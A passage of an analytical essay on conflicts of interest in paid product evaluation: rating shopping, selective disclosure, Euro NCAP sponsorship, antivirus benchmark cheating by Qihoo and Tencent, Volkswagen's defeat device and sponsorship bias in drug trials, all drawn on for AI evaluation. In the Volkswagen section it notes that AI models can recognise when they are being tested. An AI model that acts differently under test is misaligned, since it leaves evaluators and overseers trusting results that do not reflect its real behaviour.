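Economists have studied this kind of selection in credit ratings. An issuer who dislikes one agency's rating can ask another. Bolton and colleagues noted that issuers typically paid an agency only if they had its rating published. In 2008, the president of the rating agency Moody's acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on".

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed that ratings shopping, in which an issuer chooses which agency's rating to publish, can inflate published ratings even if every agency reports truthfully. Noisier ratings differ more, so an issuer can gain more by choosing among them, as in the best-of-five example. Shopping also works only if readers do not allow for it, because readers who knew how many ratings an issuer had sought could discount the one they saw.

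Bolton and colleagues added agencies that may inflate the ratings they issue. They divided investors into "sophisticated" investors, who understand the agencies' incentives, and "trusting" investors, who take ratings at face value. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance to get a good rating. Under a broad range of assumptions, the market therefore works less efficiently with two agencies than with one.

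Lizzeri, by contrast, found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. One difference is that his certifiers commit in advance to a disclosure rule, while issuers in the ratings model see a report before deciding whether to buy it. Competition among AI evaluators is therefore more likely to help readers if developers cannot suppress results they dislike.

The ratings model also shows why changing how evaluators get paid would solve only part of the problem. If issuers pay before they see the rating, the agency no longer earns more by inflating it, but issuers can still hide bad ratings unless every rating they request is automatically disclosed. Even then, an issuer can avoid agencies it expects to be harsh. Upfront payment may also weaken the agency's incentive to do careful work, so Bolton and colleagues suggested that regulators oversee rating methods as well.

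### When silence counts as bad news

Sellers cannot gain by hiding bad results, according to a well-known argument. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of someone selling apples in a closed box that can hold up to 100. The seller may say nothing about the number but may not lie. If the seller says there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year.

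Suppose five AI developers know that their models fail 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of the time. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each model fails at the average rate of 6%, so the developers with rates of 2% and 4% do better by publishing. The other three then average 8%, so the developer with 6% publishes too. The last two average 9%, so the developer with 8% also publishes. Customers can then work out that the silent developer's model fails 10% of the time.

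This reasoning requires customers to know that every developer has a result. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) dropped that assumption to explain why company managers often withhold information. If some managers have no information to disclose, those with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

Suppose each developer has only a 50% chance of having tested its model, and customers cannot tell whether it has. Its failure rate is equally likely to be any of the five figures. A developer who has found a rate of 2%, 4% or 6% will publish, while one who has found 8% or 10% will stay silent. Customers who see no result will reason that the developer either ran no test, in which case the expected rate is 6%, or is hiding a rate that averages 9%. Weighing the two possibilities gives

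(0.5 × 6% + 0.2 × 9%)/0.7 ≈ 6.9%

where 0.2 is the chance that the developer ran a test and got one of the two worst results. Silence therefore makes a model with a 10% failure rate look more than 3 points safer than it is, even though customers have drawn the best conclusion they can. If the chance that a developer has run a test rises to 90%, only a developer with a 10% rate benefits from silence, and customers put the expected rate of a silent developer's model at about 8.6%. A public record of which tests developers had started would make hiding a result harder still.

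A sponsor who selectively publishes one test suite out of five does not appear silent, so customers may not think to ask about the other four.

Grossman also assumed that buyers could check a seller's statements at no cost after the purchase. They can count apples, but he pointed out that a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to check. A developer's claim to have the safest model is also too vague unless it specifies the test, the versions and the settings. Grossman further assumed that buyers were rational enough to treat silence as a warning. But in the ratings model, trusting investors who see no rating keep their earlier opinion, so the issuer loses little by hiding a bad rating.

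### Reputation

An evaluator who becomes known for excusing dangerous models may lose readers' trust and, eventually, business. The risk of this can keep an evaluator honest, but only if the loss is likely and large enough to outweigh the immediate gain from excusing such models.

The condition is simple in the model by Bolton and colleagues. Suppose an agency's analysis indicates that an investment is bad. The analysis is correct with probability q, and a bad investment defaults with probability d. If the agency gives a good rating anyway and the investment defaults, investors ignore its ratings from then on, and it loses future profits worth V. The agency therefore inflates the rating if its fee is greater than

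q × d × V

Suppose the fee is $1 million, the analysis is correct 90% of the time, and 20% of bad investments default. An agency that inflates a rating then has an 18% chance of getting caught, so it has reason to tell the truth only if its future profits are worth more than about $5.6 million. In a boom, when perhaps only 5% of bad investments default, those profits would have to be worth more than about $22 million. Inflated ratings are therefore more likely in good times, especially if more investors also take ratings on trust.

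For simplicity, the paper assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied. It calls this assumption "somewhat extreme", and it would be even more extreme for AI evaluation. An AI model that an evaluator wrongly passed may never cause visible harm. If it does, outsiders would still have to work out whether the evaluator saw the danger, missed it or lacked the access to find it.

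A biased comparison is harder still to detect. In the best-of-five example, the typical published lead of 2.5 points is only slightly larger than its standard error. Someone who repeated the test and found no difference could reasonably attribute the first result to chance. Readers would have good reason to suspect bias only if a long series of comparisons kept favouring their sponsors.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2008) modelled a rating agency that could build trust by rating accurately and then exploit that trust by selling inflated ratings. An evaluator's past accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that its next rating will be accurate when the contract for it is unusually valuable.

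Moore and colleagues also raised a psychological objection. Damage to a firm's reputation is distant and uncertain, while an unhappy client is an immediate problem. Even if the firm has good reason to protect its name, one auditor's career may depend on keeping one client. An auditor who sincerely believes a biased judgement will also see no reputational risk in making it.

Evaluators also have a reputation among the developers who hire them. If developers prefer lenient evaluators, an evaluator known to be strict will gain readers' trust but lose contracts. Being strict helps an evaluator win contracts only when developers need a report that sceptical readers will believe, for example because a large customer or a regulator rejects reports from evaluators with a record of leniency.

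## Product tests that makers pay for or supply

Some well-known comparative tests openly break the consumer testers' rule. Carmakers can pay for their own crash tests, and antivirus companies pay the laboratories that rank their software. In other cases, makers don't pay, but they supply a version of the product prepared for the test or forbid customers to publish their measurements.

### Crash tests that carmakers can sponsor

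The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) has rated the safety of new cars since 1997, with five stars as the top score. It is neither a government agency nor part of the car industry. European governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurers support it, 16 in all according to *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment* (van Ratingen, 2025). Insurers pay for much of the damage after a crash, so they have a reason to want strict tests.

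Carmakers pay for some of Euro NCAP's safety tests. Under its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, a member, a carmaker or a third party can nominate a car, and whoever nominates it pays for the testing. A maker can nominate a car before it goes on sale. According to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*, each member pays for at least one test a year, and makers often nominate their own models. Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* reports 108 new cars tested that year. If each member had paid for only one, other sponsors would have paid for 92. The makers' share may be smaller, since members can pay for more than one, but the review does not report it.

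Its Australian counterpart, ANCAP, reported that in one financial year car brands covered $3.62 million in vehicles and test costs, while new ratings for 37 models cost more than $18 million, according to a summary carried by RoadSafe. ANCAP relies heavily on makers to put cars forward, but it occasionally buys a car when the maker won't cooperate, according to carsales.

A carmaker that pays for a test has little say over which car Euro NCAP crashes. Whoever pays, Euro NCAP normally tests the best-selling version, with only the safety equipment that is standard across the range. A maker therefore can't earn the main rating with a luxury version with optional extras. Latin NCAP (2021), a sister programme, is stricter and rates the most basic version on sale.

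According to Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained*, the organisation generally buys a car anonymously from dealers if it is already in showrooms. But makers want a rating ready for the launch, when dealers may have no cars. Euro NCAP then picks cars at random from early production, either at the factory or from a list of vehicle identification numbers that the maker provides. The protocol calls one such procedure the "20 VIN method". Picking from a list protects less well against specially prepared cars than buying from a dealer, because the maker knows which cars are on the list. The maker would still have to prepare every car on the list to be sure that a special one was tested.

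A maker that gets caught has its rating delayed, and an early rating is what makers want most. If inspectors find prototype parts, Euro NCAP withholds the star rating until it has retested the car, normally at the maker's expense. For the maker's next two models, Euro NCAP will choose cars from dealers' stock or at the factory instead of using the list, and no sooner than a month after customers receive theirs.

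Inspectors have been worried to find airbag modules and other components with handwritten labels such as "Euro NCAP test". Matthew Avery, then head of research at the British safety company Thatcham Research, described these parts, which came from several makers, in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP investigated ‘suspicious’ car parts marked ‘for crash test only’*. Euro NCAP said it had followed up every case and had never found a deliberate attempt to cheat. One explanation from manufacturers was that their safety departments order the cars internally, and staff write the name on parts to keep to a tight production schedule. Avery thought there was a legitimate reason "99 times out of 100", but he was sure that inspectors had missed some things.

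### What a sponsoring carmaker can still influence

The sponsor usually chooses the laboratory, although Euro NCAP makes the final decision. A maker that sponsors a test therefore has some opportunity to look for a lenient laboratory. Euro NCAP limits this by allowing a brand no more than three consecutive tests at the same laboratory, but a brand could still alternate between two that it prefers.

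Who pays for the test also matters when a maker fails to supply technical data. If a Euro NCAP member is paying, the car gets no score for the part of the assessment that needs the data. If the maker is paying, testing cannot start until the data arrive. Euro NCAP's statement that the testing process is identical for all sponsors is therefore slightly too strong.

Makers' engineers can attend while the laboratory prepares a car, and can ask for corrections. Euro NCAP's *OEM Pre-test Data* (2026) forbids them to change anything that would influence the result, such as the position of a dummy. Laboratory staff warn any engineer they suspect of interfering, and send the engineer off the site if it happens again. The tester can therefore use the maker's knowledge while making the decisions itself, as Stiftung Warentest does with its advisory boards.

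A car maker can ask for another test if the first one reveals an unexpected fault. The maker must identify the cause, pay for the work, change its production line and update cars already sold. The new result then replaces the old one. After a seat latch failed in a test of the MG 3, for example, MG redesigned the part and took action on cars already sold. As with Tesla's brakes, the final score is for a car that the maker changed after the first test.

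Makers are less able to hide a bad result. Under the protocol, a sponsor cannot cancel a formal agreement, although there is also a provision for billing sponsors who withdraw. If a car still has no rating six months after the first registrations, a member can take over the sponsorship, so withdrawing might delay a bad rating without preventing it.

None of this measures whether sponsored cars get better ratings than they deserve. No published study appears to compare sponsored with unsponsored Euro NCAP results, and the star ratings would make a small effect hard to see. Of the 166 cars tested from 2023 to 2025, 118 (71%) earned five stars, 41 earned four and seven earned three. Even if makers had sponsored exactly half of them, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' five-star rates would be

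√(0.71 × 0.29 × (1/83 + 1/83)) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. A researcher would need a gap of about 14 points to be reasonably confident that it was not chance. Such a gap still wouldn't prove bias, because makers probably volunteer the cars they expect to do well.

A maker that requests a test doesn't always get a good rating. Automotive World reported that Latin NCAP gave two stars to a Toyota and three to Volkswagen's Amarok pickup in tests the makers had volunteered for. These results don't show how the same cars would have scored if someone else had paid. Latin NCAP regularly states whether a maker volunteered or, as in a 2022 report in Automotive World, gave no cooperation at all, so a researcher could at least start to compare the two groups.

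### Antivirus laboratories and their customers

Antivirus testing is closer to AI evaluation because the product is software that its maker can change overnight. A laboratory typically exposes each program to malicious files and websites, then measures how many it blocks, how often it raises false alarms and how much it slows the computer. AV-Comparatives in Austria, AV-TEST in Germany and Virus Bulletin in Britain publish some of the best-known results.

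The antivirus laboratories AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives both charge vendors for taking part in tests and for related services, which can include detailed data on missed threats and the right to display an award. Readers don't normally learn how much each vendor pays. The contract also gives the tester some power over the vendor. In a 2015 notice about suspected cheating, quoted in a forum thread titled *AV-Comparatives* (2015), AV-Comparatives referred to vendors "in breach of contract".

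Vendors can decline to take part, and this may distort the comparison more than the fee does. In 2011 AV-Comparatives expanded one of its tests to cover how well programs recognise malware by its behaviour, and the number of products fell from 15 to 12. In another forum thread about AV-Comparatives, a contributor listed there as an antivirus expert in Innsbruck, the laboratory's home city, said that some vendors without strong behavioural detection preferred not to opt in. Some of the likely losers had therefore removed themselves from the later test, so even perfect measurements of the remaining 12 products could have made the market look better than it was.

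The industry's standards body, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), has both vendors and testers as members. In 2018 it adopted a testing standard that mainly governs dealings between the two. Testers must give vendors notice and a test plan, let them comment, and hear their objections to the results. They must also disclose conflicts of interest, but the standard does not bar them from taking vendors' money. Notice protects vendors from badly configured tests, but it also gives dishonest vendors time to prepare.

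### Qihoo 360 and Tencent

In spring 2015, the testing laboratories AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin withdrew all the certifications they had given that year to Qihoo 360, a large Chinese antivirus vendor. Qihoo's program contained four detection engines, including its own QVM engine and one licensed from the Romanian company Bitdefender. Every copy that Qihoo submitted for testing had the Bitdefender engine on and QVM off. According to the laboratories' joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*, ordinary users in Qihoo's main markets appeared to get the opposite settings. The laboratories' data showed that the users' settings gave considerably weaker protection and probably more false alarms.

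Computerworld reported that the laboratories had taken the software directly from Qihoo because it was not widely available outside China. They might have received the special version even if they had downloaded the software themselves, because Qihoo had also put that version on seemingly public parts of its websites. To test the product that customers use, a tester has to get it where most customers do, with the same settings.

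Users could have switched on the Bitdefender engine themselves, but most people leave settings alone, which is why most tests use the defaults. Qihoo eventually confirmed to the labs that the submitted configuration differed from the default. In public, it denied having sent them a different version, and it pulled out of their tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. By 2017 Qihoo was back at AV-TEST, which certified the default engine and a version with added Avira and Bitdefender engines as two separate products. This simple fix let readers tell which version had earned a score.

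Qihoo had accused two Chinese rivals, Baidu and Tencent, of similar tricks. The laboratories found markers naming test laboratories in both companies' products, but no evidence that the markers gave either company a significant advantage. About a week later, they found that Tencent's software had a list of the exact programs, such as Acrobat Reader, in which AV-TEST timed ordinary tasks to measure how much an antivirus program slows a computer. The software skipped checking those programs, which made it look faster.

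AV-TEST became suspicious because Tencent's performance had improved so much from one month to the next. The list identified programs by name, so the testers renamed them to confirm the trick, and Tencent's performance dropped sharply, AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, said in iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*. The list had also grown each month to include the tools for the next benchmark. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin thought Tencent kept the list up to date because its software sent so much data back from users' computers that the testers could hardly keep anything secret, according to The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015).

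Buying the product anonymously would not have stopped this, because the list was in all of Tencent's recent public versions. The sample was genuine, but its score did not reflect how it performed outside the test. Customers may even have been less safe, since criminals could have hidden malware under one of the exempted names. A small change to the test exposed Tencent, though it shouldn't have affected an honestly designed product.

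Paying the laboratories does not seem to have protected either company. The laboratories punished vendors who took part in their paid tests, and by acting together they made it harder for an offender to move to a more lenient laboratory. Once the cheating was known, they also had their own reputations to defend. They would have had no such reason to act against less visible leniency, such as choosing malware that a regular customer's product handles well.

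### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a test

In February 2017, NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, was about to publish a comparison that included Falcon, a security product from CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike had earlier hired NSS for private tests but did not want to be in the public one, and it asked a federal court in Delaware to stop publication. The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* (2017) reported that the court refused. NSS then published a "caution" rating for Falcon.

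CrowdStrike argued that NSS had broken their contract and the product's licence, and had gained access through a reseller's account. It told SecurityWeek that it had suspended the account as soon as it found out, so any results were incomplete. Unlike a carmaker, which can't disable a car that a tester has bought, a company whose product depends on its own servers can end a test halfway through and then truthfully object that the tester didn't finish. Most leading AI models also run on their developers' servers.

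NSS settled the dispute in 2019, retracting the result and apologising (Dark Reading, *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'*, 2019). It acknowledged that its testing had been incomplete and that it had not properly configured Falcon with its preventive features switched on. The settlement's terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far legal costs influenced what NSS conceded. If NSS described the configuration error correctly, a cooperative vendor could have pointed it out quickly.

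NSS had meanwhile sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and AMTSO in September 2018. NSS Labs (2019) said it had found evidence that vendors were conspiring to avoid independent tests and using AMTSO's protocols to lend legitimacy to testers who favoured their products. A federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claims in August 2019, partly because NSS had not shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market, according to SearchSecurity. The judge allowed NSS to amend its complaint, but NSS dropped the case that December, so no court decided whether vendors had used AMTSO's standard to exclude strict testers.

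### Licences that forbid publishing results

Database companies have used licence terms, rather than payment, to control which test results are published. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's did poorly. Oracle then added a term to its licence that barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its consent. Other vendors copied the term, which became known as the "DeWitt clause". Researchers bound by such a clause often replace a commercial product's name with a label such as "DBMS-X", so readers cannot tell which product was slow.

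A vendor with such a clause can create bias even if every tester is independent, competent and unpaid. Suppose many laboratories each compare two equally fast databases. Their results vary by chance around zero, with a standard error of 5%. If the vendor of database A consents only when A wins, the average lead in the published results will be

√(2/π) × 5% ≈ 4%

The 4% figure is the mean of the upper half of a normal distribution, and it stays the same however many laboratories take part. Twenty published comparisons that all favour A would look like overwhelming evidence, even though another twenty that favoured B might have gone unpublished. If both vendors have clauses requiring their consent to publish, the one that lost can block publication, and readers may get no comparison at all.

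Courts have sometimes limited these terms. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, told customers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without its approval. New York's attorney general sued after the company demanded that the magazine *Network World* retract a critical review of its firewall. In 2003 a state court barred the company from using the wording because it was deceptive, but did not outlaw benchmark clauses in general. Some vendors have dropped their clauses voluntarily. The data company Databricks removed its clause in 2021, during a public argument with its rival Snowflake over whose system was faster.

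### Volkswagen's defeat device

The best-known special sample was a car that anyone could buy. Before a diesel car goes on sale in the United States, its maker has to show that the exhaust meets legal limits, which is a conformity assessment rather than a comparative test. In the standard laboratory test, the car drives on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds.

Volkswagen wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a test on rollers, the wheels turn but nobody steers, and the speeds follow a published pattern. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road, it made them less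 effective, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

Picking a product at random ensures that the tester has the same product as customers, but it may still behave differently during a test. Software in some Volkswagen diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran, so an inspector who picked one of these cars at random from a showroom would have got the same clean result as one who accepted a car from the company. AI models can also recognise when they are being tested.

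The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned a team at West Virginia University to measure how well diesels sold in America performed in everyday driving. The researchers, who were not looking for fraud, rented or borrowed three cars, fitted them with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had passed emissions tests in a California regulator's laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit, so the equipment and the roads were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

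The team published its results in 2014 but could not say why the two settings differed. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but California retested them and found only a slight improvement. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software used in the deception.

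The outsiders needed very little from Volkswagen because they had cars, a method that the software's programmers had not anticipated, and the freedom to publish. But proving intent required the power to keep Volkswagen's next models off the market, which only regulators had.

### What the known cases leave out

| Case | What went wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Qihoo 360 | Test copies had different settings from users' copies | Laboratories compared the two |
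| Tencent | Software skipped the test's own tools | Testers noticed a sudden improvement and renamed the tools |
| CrowdStrike and NSS Labs | Vendor withdrew access, and tester misconfigured the product | Lawsuits and a settlement |
| Database licences | Vendors could veto publication | The terms are in the licences |
| Volkswagen | Cars ran cleanly only during tests | Outsiders measured emissions on the road |

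The evaluator's fee is not the direct cause of any failure in the table, but this does not show that fees are harmless. A switched engine or a list of file names is physical evidence that an investigator can show to others, while an evaluator who gives a paying customer the benefit of the doubt leaves no such evidence. Case histories will therefore contain more tampering with samples than leniency, even if leniency is far more common.

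Counts of known cases also miss undetected fraud, so they depend on how hard anyone looks as well as on how many companies cheat. Volkswagen sold cars with test-cheating software from the 2009 model year, and for about five years their clean laboratory results looked like evidence that the system worked. Avery told Auto Express that suspiciously marked car parts had become rarer, and credited both the emissions scandal and makers' awareness that inspectors were watching. Marked parts would also have become rarer if makers had learned not to write on them.

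## Statistical studies of sponsored comparisons and reviews

Leniency that can't be detected in a single test should still show up across many tests, as better results for products when their makers pay. Medicine has some of the best data on this, because drug companies often fund trials comparing their own drug with a rival's.

### Head-to-head drug trials

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined the abstracts of 30 trials that compared newer antipsychotics, which doctors prescribe for schizophrenia, with each other. Each trial had funding from a maker of one of the drugs. The researchers replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and removed the doses. Two physicians who did not know who had funded the trials then scored each abstract from 1 to 6 according to which drug it favoured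 and how strongly.

The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%). If each drug had had an even chance, the sponsors' drugs would do at least this well about four times in a million. The two physicians agreed every time on which drug an abstract favoured. When rival companies had each sponsored trials comparing the same two drugs, the trials tended to reach opposite conclusions.

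The scale had no neutral score, however. Scores of 3 and 4 both meant the drugs were about equal, with a slight lean one way or the other, so the 90% includes any abstract that only slightly favored the sponsor's drug. The physicians were also judging the trials' conclusions, not their measurements.

A win that sponsors nearly always get tells readers very little. Suppose that either drug is equally likely to be better, and that a sponsor's trial favours its own drug 95% of the time when that drug is better and 85% of the time when it is worse. A win then raises the probability that the sponsor's drug is better from 50% to only

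0.95/(0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%

A defeat is rarer but tells readers more, since it lowers the probability to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15), or 25%.

Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, studied trials beyond psychiatry. They took a random half of the randomised trials published in 2011 and kept the 319 that compared active treatments directly and had at least 100 patients. They counted a result as favourable if the experimental treatment did significantly better than the standard one on at least one main outcome. They also counted it as favourable if a trial designed only to show that a treatment was no worse than the standard, or about equal to it, met that goal.

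By this measure, 83% of industry-funded trials had favourable results, compared with 59% of trials with only nonprofit funding and 70% of those naming no funder. After adjusting for sample size and design, the odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high with industry funding (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). When outcomes are this common, an odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of the percentages, and 83% is only about 1.4 times 59%.

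Flacco and colleagues found only three trials in which two companies had jointly paid to compare their competing treatments, an arrangement in which the companies' interests might cancel out.

Trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, show a similar tendency. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, examined 192 trials comparing a statin with another drug. The trials' conclusions favoured the test drug in 49% of cases and the comparator in 15%, and treated the two as about equal in the rest. Conclusions were much more likely to favour the test drug when its maker had paid for the trial, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from about 7 to 168, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

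### The Cochrane review

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, published the broadest survey of this evidence in 2012. In it, Lundh and colleagues pooled papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies with others. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary for family doctors, reports that industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 1.31 times as often as others (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.44). That figure is based on 3,821 drug studies and 120 studies of medical devices.

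The gap was much wider between studies funded by rival manufacturers. Conclusions were 5.9 times as likely to favour the test treatment when its own maker had paid for the study as when the comparator's maker had (2.79 to 12.49). This comparison captures bias in both directions because each maker has a reason to favour its own drug, whereas researchers without industry money have no obvious reason to favour either.

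Lundh and colleagues updated the review in 2017, and the results changed little. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on how well treatments worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. They concluded that standard measures of study quality could not explain the gap. The two kinds of study were similar on most of these measures, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and how many patients dropped out, and industry-sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which drug.

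The same thing can happen when researchers review other people's studies. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* covered reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry favoured sweeteners, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship, although a high risk of bias was about equally common in both groups. With only four sponsored reviews, the size of the difference is very uncertain, but similar scores on a risk-of-bias checklist do not guarantee that studies are equally neutral.

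### Small and null effects

Some studies have found a much smaller effect. *The effect of study sponsorship on a systematically evaluated body of evidence* (Gartlehner, Morgan and colleagues, 2010) compared how often patients responded to the same antidepressant when its maker had paid for the trial and when it had not. Patients were 1.07 times as likely to respond when the maker had paid (1.02 to 1.11). If 60% of patients responded in the other trials, about 64% would respond in the maker's. The researchers thought this difference was probably too small to matter to patients. The sponsor's drug had the better figures in 13 of their 20 trials, a much less lopsided result than for antipsychotics.

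Two members of the Heres team later helped to produce an even smaller estimate for antipsychotics. Leucht, Siafis and colleagues (2024), in *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs*, mainly studied whether results change when doctors and patients know which drug the patient is taking. In trials where at least the people rating the symptoms did not know, the average difference in overall symptoms between the sponsor's drug and its competitors was 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.04). Sponsors' drugs had a tiny advantage on symptoms such as social withdrawal and a clearer one on movement-related side effects.

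This result may differ from the 90% figure because Heres and colleagues scored conclusions, while Leucht and colleagues compared measured symptoms. Much of the sponsors' advantage may have come from which results the trial authors chose to emphasise. But the two teams used different sets of trials, and an average of zero could hide some bias if the sponsors' drugs were slightly worse than their competitors.

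Studies of other treatments differ just as widely:

- For biologics, which are medicines made from living cells or organisms, *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reported positive main results in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of others. Among trials against another active treatment, the figures were 85% and 71%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Only 37 trials in the whole sample had no declared industry funding, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.
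- For digital therapy for insomnia, *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* found no significant relationship between the risk of sponsorship bias and how much the therapy appeared to help.
- For probiotics in dentistry, by contrast, *Sponsorship Bias in Clinical Trials in the Dental Application of Probiotics* found benefits 0.6 standard deviations larger in trials with a high risk of sponsorship bias, which is a big difference by medical standards.

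Readers therefore cannot subtract a standard amount from every sponsored result.

### How a sound trial can favour its sponsor

A company can compare its drug with an unsuitable dose of a rival's. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused side effects such as stiffness and tremor without further benefit. Heres and colleagues found that trials by risperidone's competitors often allowed up to 12 mg, while its own maker used 2 to 6 mg in some trials. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which excluded its most effective dose, 20 mg.

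Eli Lilly, which makes olanzapine, may have a reasonable defence for allowing 4 to 12 mg of risperidone in its own trial. Its researchers replied that this range matched the label US regulators had approved, and that the typical dose in the trial averaged 7.2 mg, Psychiatric Times reported. Heres and colleagues also accepted that the earliest trials probably came before the evidence on the best dose.

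Timing and the choice of patients can also affect a trial's result. Doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone gradually, while patients can start olanzapine at full strength, so a short trial may end before risperidone has had its full effect. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs appeared. A trial that admits patients who have already tried risperidone without success will make the newer drug look better.

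The sponsor can also choose an outcome on which it expects to win. If a company knows that its schizophrenia drug causes little weight gain, it can run a trial against a drug that causes a lot and choose weight as the outcome. Everything in the report may be true, but doctors won't learn from it which drug treats schizophrenia better.

A company can also set itself an easier target by running a "noninferiority" trial, which only has to show that its drug is not worse than the comparator by more than an agreed margin. Heres and colleagues criticised trials that required the new drug to keep just over 60% of the comparator's effect. If the older drug lowered a symptom score by 20 points, the new drug could pass if researchers showed that it lowered the score by at least about 12 points. Flacco and colleagues found that 55 of 57 industry-funded trials designed to show noninferiority or equivalence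 succeeded. These trials are closer to conformity assessment than to a ranking, even though they include a competitor.

Many companies avoid testing their drugs against competitors' drugs. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another product of the same company, or a different dose of the same drug.

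The way a trial is reported can also bias the comparison. Heres and colleagues found that some teams described favorable results in detail but mentioned unfavorable ones only in a brief sentence at the end, or left them out. Some teams presented the same trial at several conferences under different lead authors, which made one result look like several independent ones.

Heres and colleagues thought most of these problems were subtle and did not regard them as attempts to mislead. They acknowledged that they could not prove any of the problems had changed a result. They also noted that company trials often had better data and more patients than independent trials, some of which had as few as nine patients in a group. One remedy they proposed was to ask the maker of the rival drug to suggest its dose, much as Stiftung Warentest consults industry specialists.

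### Do companies simply fund comparisons they expect to win?

Drugs may do well in trials their makers pay for because companies pay mainly for trials of good drugs. A company has usually seen results from several smaller trials of a drug before it starts a large one. If those results are accurate, its drugs could succeed in most of its large trials without any bias.

Companies' preference for testing drugs likely to win can't fully explain contradictory results, because olanzapine cannot be both better and worse than risperidone for the same patients at the same doses. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) separates the choice of drugs from the effect of the sponsor by comparing trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different sponsors tested exactly the same set of drugs. If only the choice of drugs mattered, a drug should do equally well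 against the same competitors whoever paid for the trial.

Her best-known example is the antidepressant Effexor. It did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. This example proves little by itself, because the difference could be due to chance. If funding made no difference and Effexor did better in 13 of the 17 trials, at most one of those 13 would be among the three trials with other funding about 12% of the time.

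The full sample is more convincing. According to ScienceBlog, Oostrom's initial analysis covered 509 published trials. A drug appeared 49% more effective relative to the other treatments in its trial when its maker was involved, an increase of 0.17 standard deviations from a base of 0.35. Its chance of being the most effective drug in the trial rose by 28 percentage points, from 39%.

Oostrom found that companies test more effective drugs and compare them with weaker competitors. A simple comparison of industry-funded trials with others therefore cannot separate the effect of funding from the quality of the drugs. Her method removes that problem, though sponsors might still have run their trials at a more favourable time or in more suitable patients. She got similar results when she adjusted for how long a drug had been approved.

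Oostrom then tested whether trial design or publication bias explained the remaining gap. Trials of the same drugs under different funders had similar doses, lengths and patients, and adjusting for the differences that remained barely changed the result. But when she added unpublished trials, the gap shrank, and publication bias explained most of it. The questionable doses that Heres and colleagues noticed may therefore matter less than unpublished trials, although Oostrom could not rule out design differences that the reports did not record.

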